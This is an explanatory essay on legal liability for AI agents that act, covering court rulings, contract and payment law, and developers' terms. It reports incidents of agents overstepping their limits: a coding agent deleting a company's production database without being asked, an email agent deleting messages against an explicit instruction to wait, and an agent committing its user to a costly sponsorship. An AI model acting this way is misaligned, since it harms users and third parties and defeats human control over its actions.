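# Who is liable when an AI agent acts and a human approved the action

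## How does an AI agent that acts differ from a system that answers?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools that change things outside the conversation. A program that logs in and cancels a hotel booking is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to cancel it is not. Companies now sell agents that write and run software, sort email, buy things and manage cloud servers. Many of these products stop before a risky step and show a person buttons to approve or reject it.

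It is mostly unsettled who bears the loss when a person approves an AI agent's action and the action causes serious harm. Courts have begun to rule on AI systems that gave someone a wrong answer. A wrong action that a human approved raises different problems, which are easier to understand once the terms are defined and the simpler cases are covered.

### The vocabulary

A *durable action* is one whose effects remain after the session ends, such as a deletion, a payment, a sent message or a published text. An *approval step* is a point at which software holds an agent's action until a person approves or rejects it. If the action could go ahead without that decision, there is no approval step, even if the screen shows an approve button.

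Five parties come up repeatedly. The *developer* builds the model or the agent product, which often come from different companies. The *deployer* is the business that puts the agent into use and gives it access to accounts and systems. The *user* gives the agent its task. The *reviewer* is the person the software prompts to approve or reject an action, and may be the user, another employee or a hired checker. The *injured third party* has none of these roles but suffers the damage, like a client whose files disappear. One person can fill several roles. For example, a freelancer who runs an agent on a laptop and approves its requests is deployer, user and reviewer at once.

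The word "agent" is confusing here because lawyers already use it for a person with authority to act on someone else's behalf. In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) deliberately combines the two senses by arguing that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. His argument is about who should pay. The software has no money and cannot be sued, so a person or company must bear the loss in any case.

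An accident in which an agent deletes the wrong disk can illustrate the main liability terms. Under *negligence*, a party pays because it failed to take reasonable care and harm followed. For example, the deployer may have given the agent far more access than the job needed. *Strict liability* requires no proof of carelessness and applies to some defective products, though whether an agent counts as such a product is a separate question. *Vicarious liability* makes one party pay for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee. *Comparative fault* divides the loss among the parties, sometimes including the injured party, by their share of blame, so a client that kept no copies of its files may recover less. A *superseding cause* is a later act that breaks the legal link between an earlier wrong and the harm. The developer of a faulty agent might well argue that the reviewer's approval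 was a superseding cause.

Two more terms come from research on people who work with machines. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes with repeated approval requests.

### When the system only answers

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on tort law and agents, illustrates the ordinary case with an email draft. The user types a prompt, the model produces text, and the user decides whether to send it. Nothing leaves the conversation until a person has the text in front of them and acts on it. Even if that person is lazy or in a hurry, they still make a decision, and a court can ask who made it and how carefully.

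In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case in federal court in New York, lawyers made that decision. They represented a passenger suing the airline, and they filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The court sanctioned them. By Yao's account, it found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by submitting the fake cases and then continuing to defend them after others questioned whether the cases existed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a party. A lawyer who files a brief vouches for its contents, regardless of who or what wrote it.

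In one branch of the case law, a professional who relies on a system's answer is responsible for doing so. The other branch concerns the business that gave the public the answer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot promised a traveller a discount that the company later refused to honour. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and, in Schneier's summary, held the airline just as responsible for what its chatbot told people as for what its website told them. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no other court, so it gives only limited support for a general rule. Schneier also offers a reason for the same result that is harder to dismiss. A company that hires human writers is responsible for their mistakes, and if it could avoid that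 responsibility by having software write the same sentences, the law would give it a financial incentive to fire the writers.

The most developed ruling on this branch is German. Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop spreading false claims that appeared in its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results. The judgment, which German lawyers cite as LG München I (2026), case number 26 O 869/26, is dated 28 May. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, and others treat it as a June ruling because the press reported it that month.

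The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house with twelve brands and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invoices for phone calls that never happened, and a habit of changing names. Google's system had mixed in information about unrelated companies. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies, and the article cited first did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google wrote back to ask for more information.

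Google sought the lenient rule that German law applies to search engines. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a company that merely lists other people's pages is an "indirect interferer" and has to act only once somebody notifies it of an obvious violation, while a "direct interferer" is liable for its own statements from the start. The Munich Regional Court I put Google in the stricter category because Google's AI overview used its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google could also have compared the text with the linked pages without contacting anyone. The judges also thought the reason for the lenient rule did not apply. Earlier courts had protected search engines because the internet would be unusable without them, but people can find things perfectly well without an AI summary.

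Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to blindly trust what an AI produces. This is the defence that matters most for approval clicks. The court assumed for the sake of argument that both points were true and still rejected the defence. Whoever makes a false statement generally remains liable for it even if a diligent reader could have discovered that it was false, and courts already apply this rule to newspaper readers who look only at the front page. The judges added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every link every time. Google's defence therefore relied on users doing the work that the overview was supposed to save them. Selling an agent while requiring users to inspect everything it does is awkward for the same reason.

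The Munich ruling is an interim injunction and is not final. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it owes the publishers no damages, and the judges rejected a few of the publishers' requests. Google announced an appeal and said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview content*. Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) ruled against a perfume company that had sued over AI-generated texts about imitation scents. According to The Decoder, the Berlin judges treated the overviews as a form of search result, which carries only limited liability. The Berlin case concerned trade mark and competition law, so both decisions can stand, but they are in tension.

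Most of the known German decisions hold the company responsible for its AI's text. Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that agree with the Munich ruling, and sees the German courts converging. That slightly overstates the agreement, because Berlin ruled the other way. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which has yet to rule on the question.

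*Mata* and the Munich case treat a failure to check differently because different parties were complaining. The New York lawyers got into trouble because they owed the court a check and did not do it. In Munich, Google could not excuse itself by arguing that its users should have checked. The users' chance to catch the error was of little use to the publishers it hurt, who had not typed the search, had not seen the answer before others did, and had no chance to correct it.

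### When the system acts

In Yao's second example, a user tells an agent to book the cheapest flight for a conference next week. The agent breaks the goal into smaller ones and picks a tool for the first, such as an airline's search page. It reads the result, adjusts the plan and picks another tool, repeating these steps until it has entered the payment details and completed the booking. In Yao's terms, the user settled the "what" in one sentence, and the agent settled the "how".

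The agent never shows the user most of the steps it takes to carry out an instruction, or it lists them in a log that nobody reads. Some of these steps are harmless lookups, but others have lasting effects. An answer can harm the outside world only once a person uses or believes it, whereas an action can do all its harm before anyone has decided anything about that particular step. The person who wrote the original instruction may be as surprised as everyone else. Yao points out that the agent's path can depart from both what the user meant and what the developer anticipated, which leaves a court without the obvious decision-maker it had in *Mata*.

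On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a volume, or cloud disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

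To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and, according to Crane, did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. This erased the production database, the live one with the customers' data, and the backups stored on the same volume.

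The next day, a Saturday, people turned up at rental counters to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping clients reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The outcome was less severe than the post suggests. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company has since recovered the database. Leib (2026) reported the recovery on 30 April in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, based on statements from both companies. The rental firms had a horrible weekend and a lot of manual work, but they did not permanently lose three months of records.

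Both accounts come from people with something at stake. Crane wrote while the data was still missing, had already contacted lawyers, and blamed Cursor and Railway by name. Abdelwahab was defending a product. They disagree about Railway's tokens, which Crane says could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which to pick. They agree that no one instructed the agent to delete the volume and that no one was asked to confirm the deletion.

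Abdelwahab also explains why the route was open. Railway's programming interface (API) had always carried out any request that came with a valid token. That had worked for years with scripts that engineers had written for a purpose. But a valid token showed only that somebody was entitled to delete the volume, not that anybody wanted to, and an agent holding the token could request the deletion when nobody wanted it.

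The roles at PocketOS are easy to fill in, with one exception. Anthropic and Cursor were the developers of the model and the product, PocketOS was the deployer, somebody working for PocketOS was the user, and the rental firms and their customers were the injured third parties. There was no reviewer. (Railway, which supplied the system that the agent changed, fits none of the five roles, and a lawyer for the rental firms would certainly look at it.)

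Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had deleted the volume. In its reply, the "confession" of the title, the agent reproached itself, listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. The reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model will write an explanation for whatever is in the conversation, and the explanation need not match what produced the act. The reply does bear on what instructions the agent had. Crane writes that the rules it listed were consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. The agent deleted the volume despite a written rule against running destructive commands unless asked.

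### Telling an agent to ask first

Crane describes such rules as "advisory, not enforcing". Two months earlier, Summer Yue had the same problem. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, a job that largely consists of making AI systems do what people intend.

Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the owner's computer and can manage email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue told it to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent bulk-deleted hundreds of messages anyway. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Yue's February 2026 post about the incident had drawn close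 to 10 million views.

According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction to wait because the real inbox was so large. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a much smaller test inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a long session fills that space, the software replaces the older material with a shorter version, a process known as compaction. The shorter version left out the instruction, and the agent kept working without it. Yue was not certain that this was the full explanation. The settings files had contained lines telling the agent to be proactive, and Yue had deleted all the ones that turned up but may have missed some.

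Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved the requirement to get explicit approval as a hard rule in its memory, which is another instruction it wrote for itself.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with this incident and points out that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The instruction is part of the text that the model reads, so whether the agent stops depends on whether the instruction is still in that text and how the model responds to it.

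An enforced approval step sits outside the model. The model inside an agent cannot delete an email by itself. It produces a structured request, a *tool call*, which names an operation and its target, and another program carries the operation out. A gatekeeper can be placed between the two. Yan built one for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which agents find and call tools. When the agent connects to a service, the service sends a list of its tools, and the gatekeeper labels each tool by its consequences, such as deleting, spending or sending. When the agent later makes a call, the gatekeeper looks up the rule for that label and either passes the call on, blocks it, or holds it and asks a person. If it holds a call to delete an email, the mail server does not receive the request until the person approves it. The gatekeeper still holds the call even if compaction has removed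 all of the agent's instructions.

A gatekeeper is much better than a sentence in a prompt, but it can fail in at least two ways. One is that it may not recognise a dangerous call. Yan's version uses a language model to label tools from their descriptions. In a simulation of rules that banned whole categories of action outright, it let through 14% of the tools in a banned category. Yan concludes that it is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

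Human approval must also cover the route the agent takes. Railway's website asked users to confirm before deleting a volume and then gave them 48 hours to change their mind, as Abdelwahab explains. But the agent used Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay can save data even when nobody was paying attention, but it doesn't involve human approval. Saying that a product "has human approval" therefore means little without specifying which actions need approval, and on which routes.

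The difference between an enforced approval step and an instruction in a prompt matters a great deal for liability, because only the enforced step produces an approval to argue about. Yue never approved the deletions and had in fact forbidden them. If a company tells a court that a human had to sign off on everything its agent did, but that requirement was just a line in a prompt, the company has shown only that it wanted a check.

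Ahmed asks whether the user, the developer or the absence of regulation is responsible in a case like Yue's, and reports that the researcher Kate Crawford used the term "accountability laundering" for companies' usual tactic of blaming the algorithm. Air Canada tried a version of this defence and lost. An approval step lets a company blame the person who approved the action instead.

### A running example

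The following case is invented. It keeps close to the real ones, except that here the approval step works exactly as its designers intended.

A firm stores documents for other businesses on cloud disks. It uses an agent that it bought from an outside developer, and the agent's software holds every deletion until a person approves it. One morning a manager tells the agent to bring down the storage bill. An employee has the job of answering the agent's requests, in between other work. By the middle of the afternoon there have been fifty-nine of them, nearly all trivial, and the employee has approved nearly all. The sixtieth reads "Remove unused volumes". Underneath are the two buttons and a link to the details, where the volumes appear by name. The employee clicks "approve" without opening the link. (A sixtieth request tends to get less attention than a first.)

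The software releases the command, and the agent deletes four volumes. Three were empty. The fourth contained a client's files, but the agent had classed it as unused because no program had opened them for months. The files had no backup and were worth $100,000 to the client.

The developer is the company that sold the agent, the deployer is the firm, the user is the manager, the reviewer is the employee, and the injured third party is the client, although this client has a contract with the firm. If the system had only answered questions, it would have listed four apparently unused volumes for the manager, and someone would have had to open the storage console, find them, and delete them by hand, with the client's name on the screen. Instead, the employee had only three words and a link with which to review the agent's action.

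## What do contracts decide when an agent buys, pays or promises something?

The agent in the storage example deleted a client's files, which required no agreement from anyone outside the firm. If it had instead ordered $100,000 worth of new disks, a supplier would be expecting payment and might already have shipped them. Contract law usually protects the supplier that took the order seriously over the firm whose software placed it.

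The firm also has a contract with the agent's developer. If the firm has to pay the supplier, the developer's terms largely determine how much it can recover from the developer, which is often very little.

### How software commits the person who uses it

In the United States the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for software that acts without a person reviewing each step. The term covers AI agents, but also ordinary software such as the checkout page of an online shop.

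Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. The drafters explain in their official comment that the required intention comes from how people program and use the machine. A company therefore cannot escape an order by proving that none of its staff knew about it when the computer sent it.

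Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. Their example is a computer programmed to order goods when inventory data meet certain conditions.

That example fits today's agents poorly. Whoever set up the reordering system chose the conditions, so each order carries out that person's earlier decision. But a user who asks an AI agent to "find us some decent office chairs" has decided almost nothing, and another company did most of the programming. The UETA leaves some room for this difference. Under section 9, the effect of a record depends on the surrounding circumstances, and section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, concludes that if your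 agent clicks "I agree" or places an order, "that is probably your agreement", and the statute supports little more certainty than that.

An agent that buys something may also accept the shop's terms of use, which its user has never seen. A law firm article republished on Mondaq says it is unsettled whether the user then had notice of the terms and gave informed consent. Patel adds in *Contracting by Agent* that assent becomes hard to locate when it is spread over settings, permissions and individual steps.

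The international model takes a similar approach, with one useful addition. The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under its default rule, the person who uses an automated system for a purpose answers for what the system does. But the other side may not rely on an action that this person could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known as much. The UETA has no such rule for surprising actions. (A model law has no force until a country enacts it.)

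### Tool or representative?

Lawyers disagree about whether the rules for human agents should apply to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency is an influential summary of American law that judges often follow but need not. According to Dickinson Wright, it treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law* explains that agency under UK law is a relationship between two persons based on mutual consent. Software is not a person, so it is not an agent there either.

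If a human agent exceeds their authority, such as a clerk with permission to spend $500 who signs a contract for $50,000, the employer can sometimes refuse to honour the contract. On the strict view that an AI agent is only a tool, its user has no such defence, because the user is treated as having signed whatever the agent signed. Dickinson Wright accordingly warns companies that they cannot claim their software acted independently.

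The article on Mondaq expects American courts to borrow the agency rules anyway. Three of them matter most.

*Actual authority* is what the user has permitted. The permission can be express, as with an instruction or a setting, or implied, as when the user has repeatedly let the agent do the same kind of task. *Apparent authority* exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the user did, that the agent may act. Under *ratification*, a user who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal may be treated as having authorised it.

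Clicking "approve" on a clearly described purchase gives the agent express authority to make it. Implied authority is a risk for anybody who approves a lot of requests. If the employee at the storage firm had approved fifty-nine small orders from the same supplier, the supplier's lawyer could argue that the firm had impliedly authorised such orders, including the sixtieth.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case, a federal court in California let claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, could be liable as the employers' agent. Workday is a company, and companies can clearly be legal agents, so the case is little evidence about whether a program can be one, though people sometimes cite it as proof that AI can.

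The choice between the two views probably matters less than it seems. Under agency rules, apparent authority binds the user in many cases where the agent overstepped, so the result is often the same as under the tool view. The results differ most when the outsider had reason to suspect a problem. Even then, a court that regards the agent as a tool can apply the law of mistake.

### The right to undo an error

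Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that leaves its user paying for a hundred self-heating mugs of matcha tea. It examines whether such deals are binding when the agent makes a mistake or exceeds its authority, and discusses the provisions on errors in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA).

Those are in section 10, which Arizona State Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* reproduces as state law. It gives individuals a right to cancel, and the simplest example has no AI agent on the buyer's side. Suppose a shopper wants one mug but types 100 into a shop's automated order form. The form is the shop's electronic agent, and it sends the order straight through without giving the shopper a chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper can cancel, but on learning of the error must promptly tell the shop and say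 that they did not intend to be bound. They must also take reasonable steps to return the mugs, and they must not have used them or gained any value from them.

The last condition is strict. A person who accidentally buys a market report cannot cancel after getting access to it, because access is itself a benefit. The drafters also rule out cancellation if the goods change in value before the buyer can send them back.

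A shop can remove the right to cancel by adding a confirmation screen. If the form displays "You are ordering 100 mugs" and waits for a second click, the shopper has had an opportunity to correct the error, and section 10 no longer gives them that right. The drafters intended this result, to give businesses a reason to build such safeguards, and they used a confirmation screen as an example.

The rule is much less helpful if the shopper typed nothing and their AI agent ordered the hundred mugs. Section 10 covers an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", but here the shopper's own agent made the error. The official comment limits the right to human errors and treats a program's error as a "system error", to which other rules apply.

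The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* seems to read section 10 more generously. It warns organisations that users may be able to avoid purchases if an agent offers no way to catch errors beforehand, and recommends confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size. The advice is sensible, and the legal reading works when the shop supplies the agent, because a shopper who gives it a wrong number is dealing with the shop's program. The reading is harder to defend when the agent comes from an independent developer. One could call the agent the developer's rather than the user's, but that would give the user a right against the developer, not against the shop that has the money.

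The buyer has two other possible ways to cancel. The first applies if the buyer and the shop agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a query for every order of more than ten items. The buyer can cancel if they followed the procedure, the shop did not, and the shop would have caught the mistake by following it. This covers machine errors as well as human ones, but few people negotiate such procedures before a small purchase.

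The second is the ordinary law of mistake. In general, a party who alone was mistaken can escape a contract if they did not bear the risk of the mistake and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop might well have reason to know of a mistake when it receives an order for a hundred mugs from a private address, but a hotel would have no reason to know that a guest had wanted a room costing $80 less. A court could also decide that people who let an agent shop unsupervised bear the risk of its mistakes.

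Section 10 prevents the parties from contracting out of the right to cancel or the law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a clause making the consumer solely liable for the system's errors cannot override the section.

Confirmation screens also leave a gap when an AI agent does the shopping. The agent sees the screen and clicks the button, so the shop gives the chance to correct an error to the same software that made it.

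### The Davos sponsorship

The best real example is one Yao recounts from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

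No court ruled on the sponsorship, and Swiss law might well have governed it. Under the American rules, Heyneman would start from a weak position, because an electronic agent and a human can form a contract, and what the agent agreed to counts as his act. He would also have no right to cancel under section 10, both because his own agent made the mistake and because the other side was a human being rather than an electronic agent.

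The agency rules give him a stronger argument. He asked for a speaking slot or meetings, which is hard to read as permission for a five-figure sponsorship, though permission to pay a modest registration fee would be easier to argue. Yao also thinks that such a general request should not authorise a commitment of this kind.

The businessman's best argument is apparent authority. He would need to point to something Heyneman did, because an agent cannot create its own authority by claiming to have it. Letting the agent write in Heyneman's name might be enough, especially if nothing in the messages showed that software was negotiating. If the businessman knew he was dealing with an experimental AI agent, his belief that it could commit $31,000 looks much less reasonable.

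The argument that Heyneman ratified the deal seems weak. As soon as the problem came up, he said he could not pay, which is nearly the opposite of accepting the deal. The later payment looks more like a new and smaller bargain, although the organisers could argue that he accepted part of what the agent had negotiated. None of this helped him much in practice, because the organisers could keep him out without suing anyone.

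If the agent had woken Heyneman and shown him a screen that read "Agree to pay CHF 24,000 for a corporate sponsorship", and he had clicked "approve", he would have given express authority for that exact commitment, which would have settled the case. A court would be unlikely to accept being half asleep as a defence.

If the screen had read "Confirm Davos arrangements", Heyneman could still argue that he never authorised a sponsorship. But the businessman, who would not have seen the screen, would have received an acceptance from Heyneman's side either way, so his argument from apparent authority would be just as strong. The vague wording would therefore matter mainly in a dispute between Heyneman and the company that wrote it.

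Yao would put much of the responsibility on that company. If the product let an agent negotiate and agree to payments without spending caps, limited authority or a confirmation step suited to the risk, its developer or deployer might be liable for failing to restrain the agent. For Yao, the user's liability depends on whether they controlled or "knowingly approved" the means, so approving three vague words should count for less than approving a stated price.

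Yao applies similar reasoning to people who turn approvals off. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket power to make contracts or payments might share the fault, and an informed, specific choice to let it run by itself would strengthen the developer's defence. This proposal concerns how to divide the loss afterwards, so it would not give the businessman a worse contract.

### When the money has already gone

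An agent with access to a bank account can complete a purchase before anyone questions whether it had authority to make it. In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts and limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers. Credit cards fall under different rules. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

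The last part can defeat a claim on its own. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) discusses agents that buy 260 of something and points out that the consumer must show they received no benefit. A consumer who keeps the goods will find that difficult.

The bigger obstacle is that the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The exclusion applies even when that person exceeds their permission. If you lend your brother a debit card for groceries and he buys a television, the bank does not have to refund you.

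How this applies to software is unclear, but the consumer seems to bear the loss on either reading. If the agent is a tool, the consumer initiated the transfer, so it does not count as unauthorized. If the company operating the agent counts as the other person, the consumer gave that company the means of access, and the exclusion applies. Entering a banking password into an agent's settings may therefore give up much of the protection that people assume they have. Telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers helps only with later payments.

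Dickinson Bradshaw suggests that a consumer might avoid liability if someone fraudulently induced them to hand over the information by claiming the agent would not make such purchases. This might work against a fraudster with a fake shopping agent, but a malfunction in a legitimate product is not fraud.

### A bill for consumer agents

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers.

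The bill would give users a right to have such an agent access large online platforms for them, and covered platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms. Companies providing agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and owe duties that no contract could waive. They would have to follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep auditable records. Breaches could lead to civil penalties.

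S. 5051 would not settle when an agent's promise binds its user, or how to divide the loss among the consumer, seller, platform and agent provider when an agent with valid access does something its user did not authorise. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill would require the hotel's platform to give the agent access and the agent's provider to keep a record of the booking, but who pays for the room would still depend on the rules discussed above.

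The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses and someone will have to introduce it again.

### What developers' terms require

Developers are already assigning responsibility by contract, before Congress legislates. Anthropic's consumer terms make consumers responsible for all the input they submit "and all Actions", which are things Claude does on the user's behalf.

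Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business customers, make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account". The customer must also evaluate whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic thus leaves the customer to decide which actions need human approval and to pay for the review. That may be reasonable, since Anthropic cannot know what every customer is doing with its models.

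Two kinds of clause then determine who bears the loss. A *liability cap* limits what one party can recover from the other. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other party's losses when an outsider makes a claim.

Anthropic's terms cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They also exclude liability for several types of loss, including consequential losses such as lost profits and lost data. For trial products, called beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap on the company's liability to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less.

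Suppose the developer in the storage example used the same commercial terms, and the firm had paid the developer $6,000 over the past year. The firm owes its client $100,000 for the deleted files and wants to recover this from the developer. It could recover at most $6,000, and it might get nothing, because the developer would argue that the terms exclude lost data.

An indemnity could help the firm if it covered the client's claim. Anthropic promises to defend customers only against claims that their authorised use of the service infringes a third party's intellectual property, and it offers no comparable protection when an agent deletes the wrong disk.

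The customer's promise to Anthropic is wider. It covers outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. The liability cap does not apply to these promises, so a customer that can recover only $6,000 from Anthropic might owe it far more. The customer owes less, or nothing, to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement.

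Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that since 12 November 2026 Anthropic's policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions affecting people's rights and wellbeing. A business that lets an agent make such decisions alone breaks the policy. If a person harmed by one of those decisions sues Anthropic, the business's contract with Anthropic may require it to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment.

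OpenAI's agreements have similar features, though they don't match exactly. Loyal Agents, a project that collects AI companies' terms, quotes a clause from the Services Agreement of 1 January 2026 under which OpenAI and the customer are "not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". This wording, which is standard in business contracts, makes it harder for a customer to claim that OpenAI itself represented them or owed them an agent's loyalty. It does not decide whether the customer must honour an order that OpenAI's software placed.

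OpenAI's newer Business Hub terms deal with agents directly. The hub, launched in November 2026, shows businesses how their websites appear in ChatGPT and lets them run a "Business Agent", essentially a chatbot for the business. The original terms seemed to make businesses give up legal claims unrelated to the agent. OpenAI rewrote them on 18 November after a journalist asked about them, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. Businesses now give up claims arising from their own agent. One lawyer told Digiday that a business could still sue for money, but not for a court order stopping OpenAI from using certain customer data.

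### The "solely responsible" clause

In November 2026, Dickinson Wright warned that a major AI provider's new commercial terms made business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. It did not name the provider, but National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the same words from terms that Meta planned to bring in on 30 October 2026. Under those terms, customers would "assume any and all risks" of the AI features and the content those features produced.

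Meta has since paused the new terms indefinitely, according to Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026). The outcry was mainly about another provision, which let Meta collect content from its business customers' websites. According to the same article, a company has to give customers proper notice and get their assent before new terms bind them, so posting a new page is not enough by itself.

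Pausing those terms leaves some of the risk in place. According to National Law Review, a separate document, Meta's Business AI Terms, requires customers to indemnify Meta for claims arising from their use of its Business Agents. If such an agent misstates a shop's refund policy on WhatsApp, the shop may be liable to the buyer and also have to pay Meta's legal costs.

Meta's wording may not be typical. *What Are Agentic AI Systems?*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM, reviewed several agent platforms' contracts and found that most had only standard disclaimers and the usual warnings about AI. Few dealt with problems specific to agents. A business's contract is therefore unlikely to say explicitly who pays for an agent's unauthorised purchase, although a general cap on liability or a clause about account activity may still decide the question.

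### Why these terms do not bind a stranger

A contract limits the rights of the people who agreed to it. The client whose files disappeared never accepted the developer's terms, so the twelve-month cap does not limit what the client can claim from the developer. The client still needs a legal basis for that claim, such as negligence. The client's contract with the storage firm may contain a separate cap.

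An indemnity does not change the stranger's rights either. If the client sues the developer and wins, the developer pays the client and then tries to recover the money from the storage firm. If the firm is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss. The article on Mondaq likewise says that an agreement between a business and its supplier does not bind consumers or regulators. It adds that courts may look closely at disclaimers by a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

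Kim (2026) would distinguish more explicitly between harm to users and harm to third parties. Companies would be strictly liable for harm to third parties, but in disputes about harm to users they could still rely on terms that assert their property rights, including rules for using their products. Kim argues that a company selling technology on a mass scale should be able to set rules of conduct for its customers, but should not be able to use fine print to escape responsibility for what it sells.

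### When a court can ignore the fine print

American courts can refuse to enforce a term against a party that clicked "I agree" if the term is unconscionable, which means roughly that it is grossly unfair and that the weaker side had no real choice. Businesses rarely win this argument, because judges expect them to read what they sign.

Consumers in the EU and the UK have stronger protection. A standard term does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. A clause that made consumers pay for every mistake by an agent they could neither inspect nor control would clearly be open to challenge. UK law also gives business customers some protection, because a company that uses standard terms to limit its liability for negligence generally has to show that the limit is reasonable. But Anthropic chooses Irish law and arbitration in Dublin for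 business customers in the UK and the European Economic Area, so a British firm might have to argue about which country's rules apply before it could challenge the limit.

Regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. On 24 November 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority confirmed that Meta had amended the consumer terms for its personal AI agent, Muse, after discussions with the regulator (Legal 500, *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK*, 2026).

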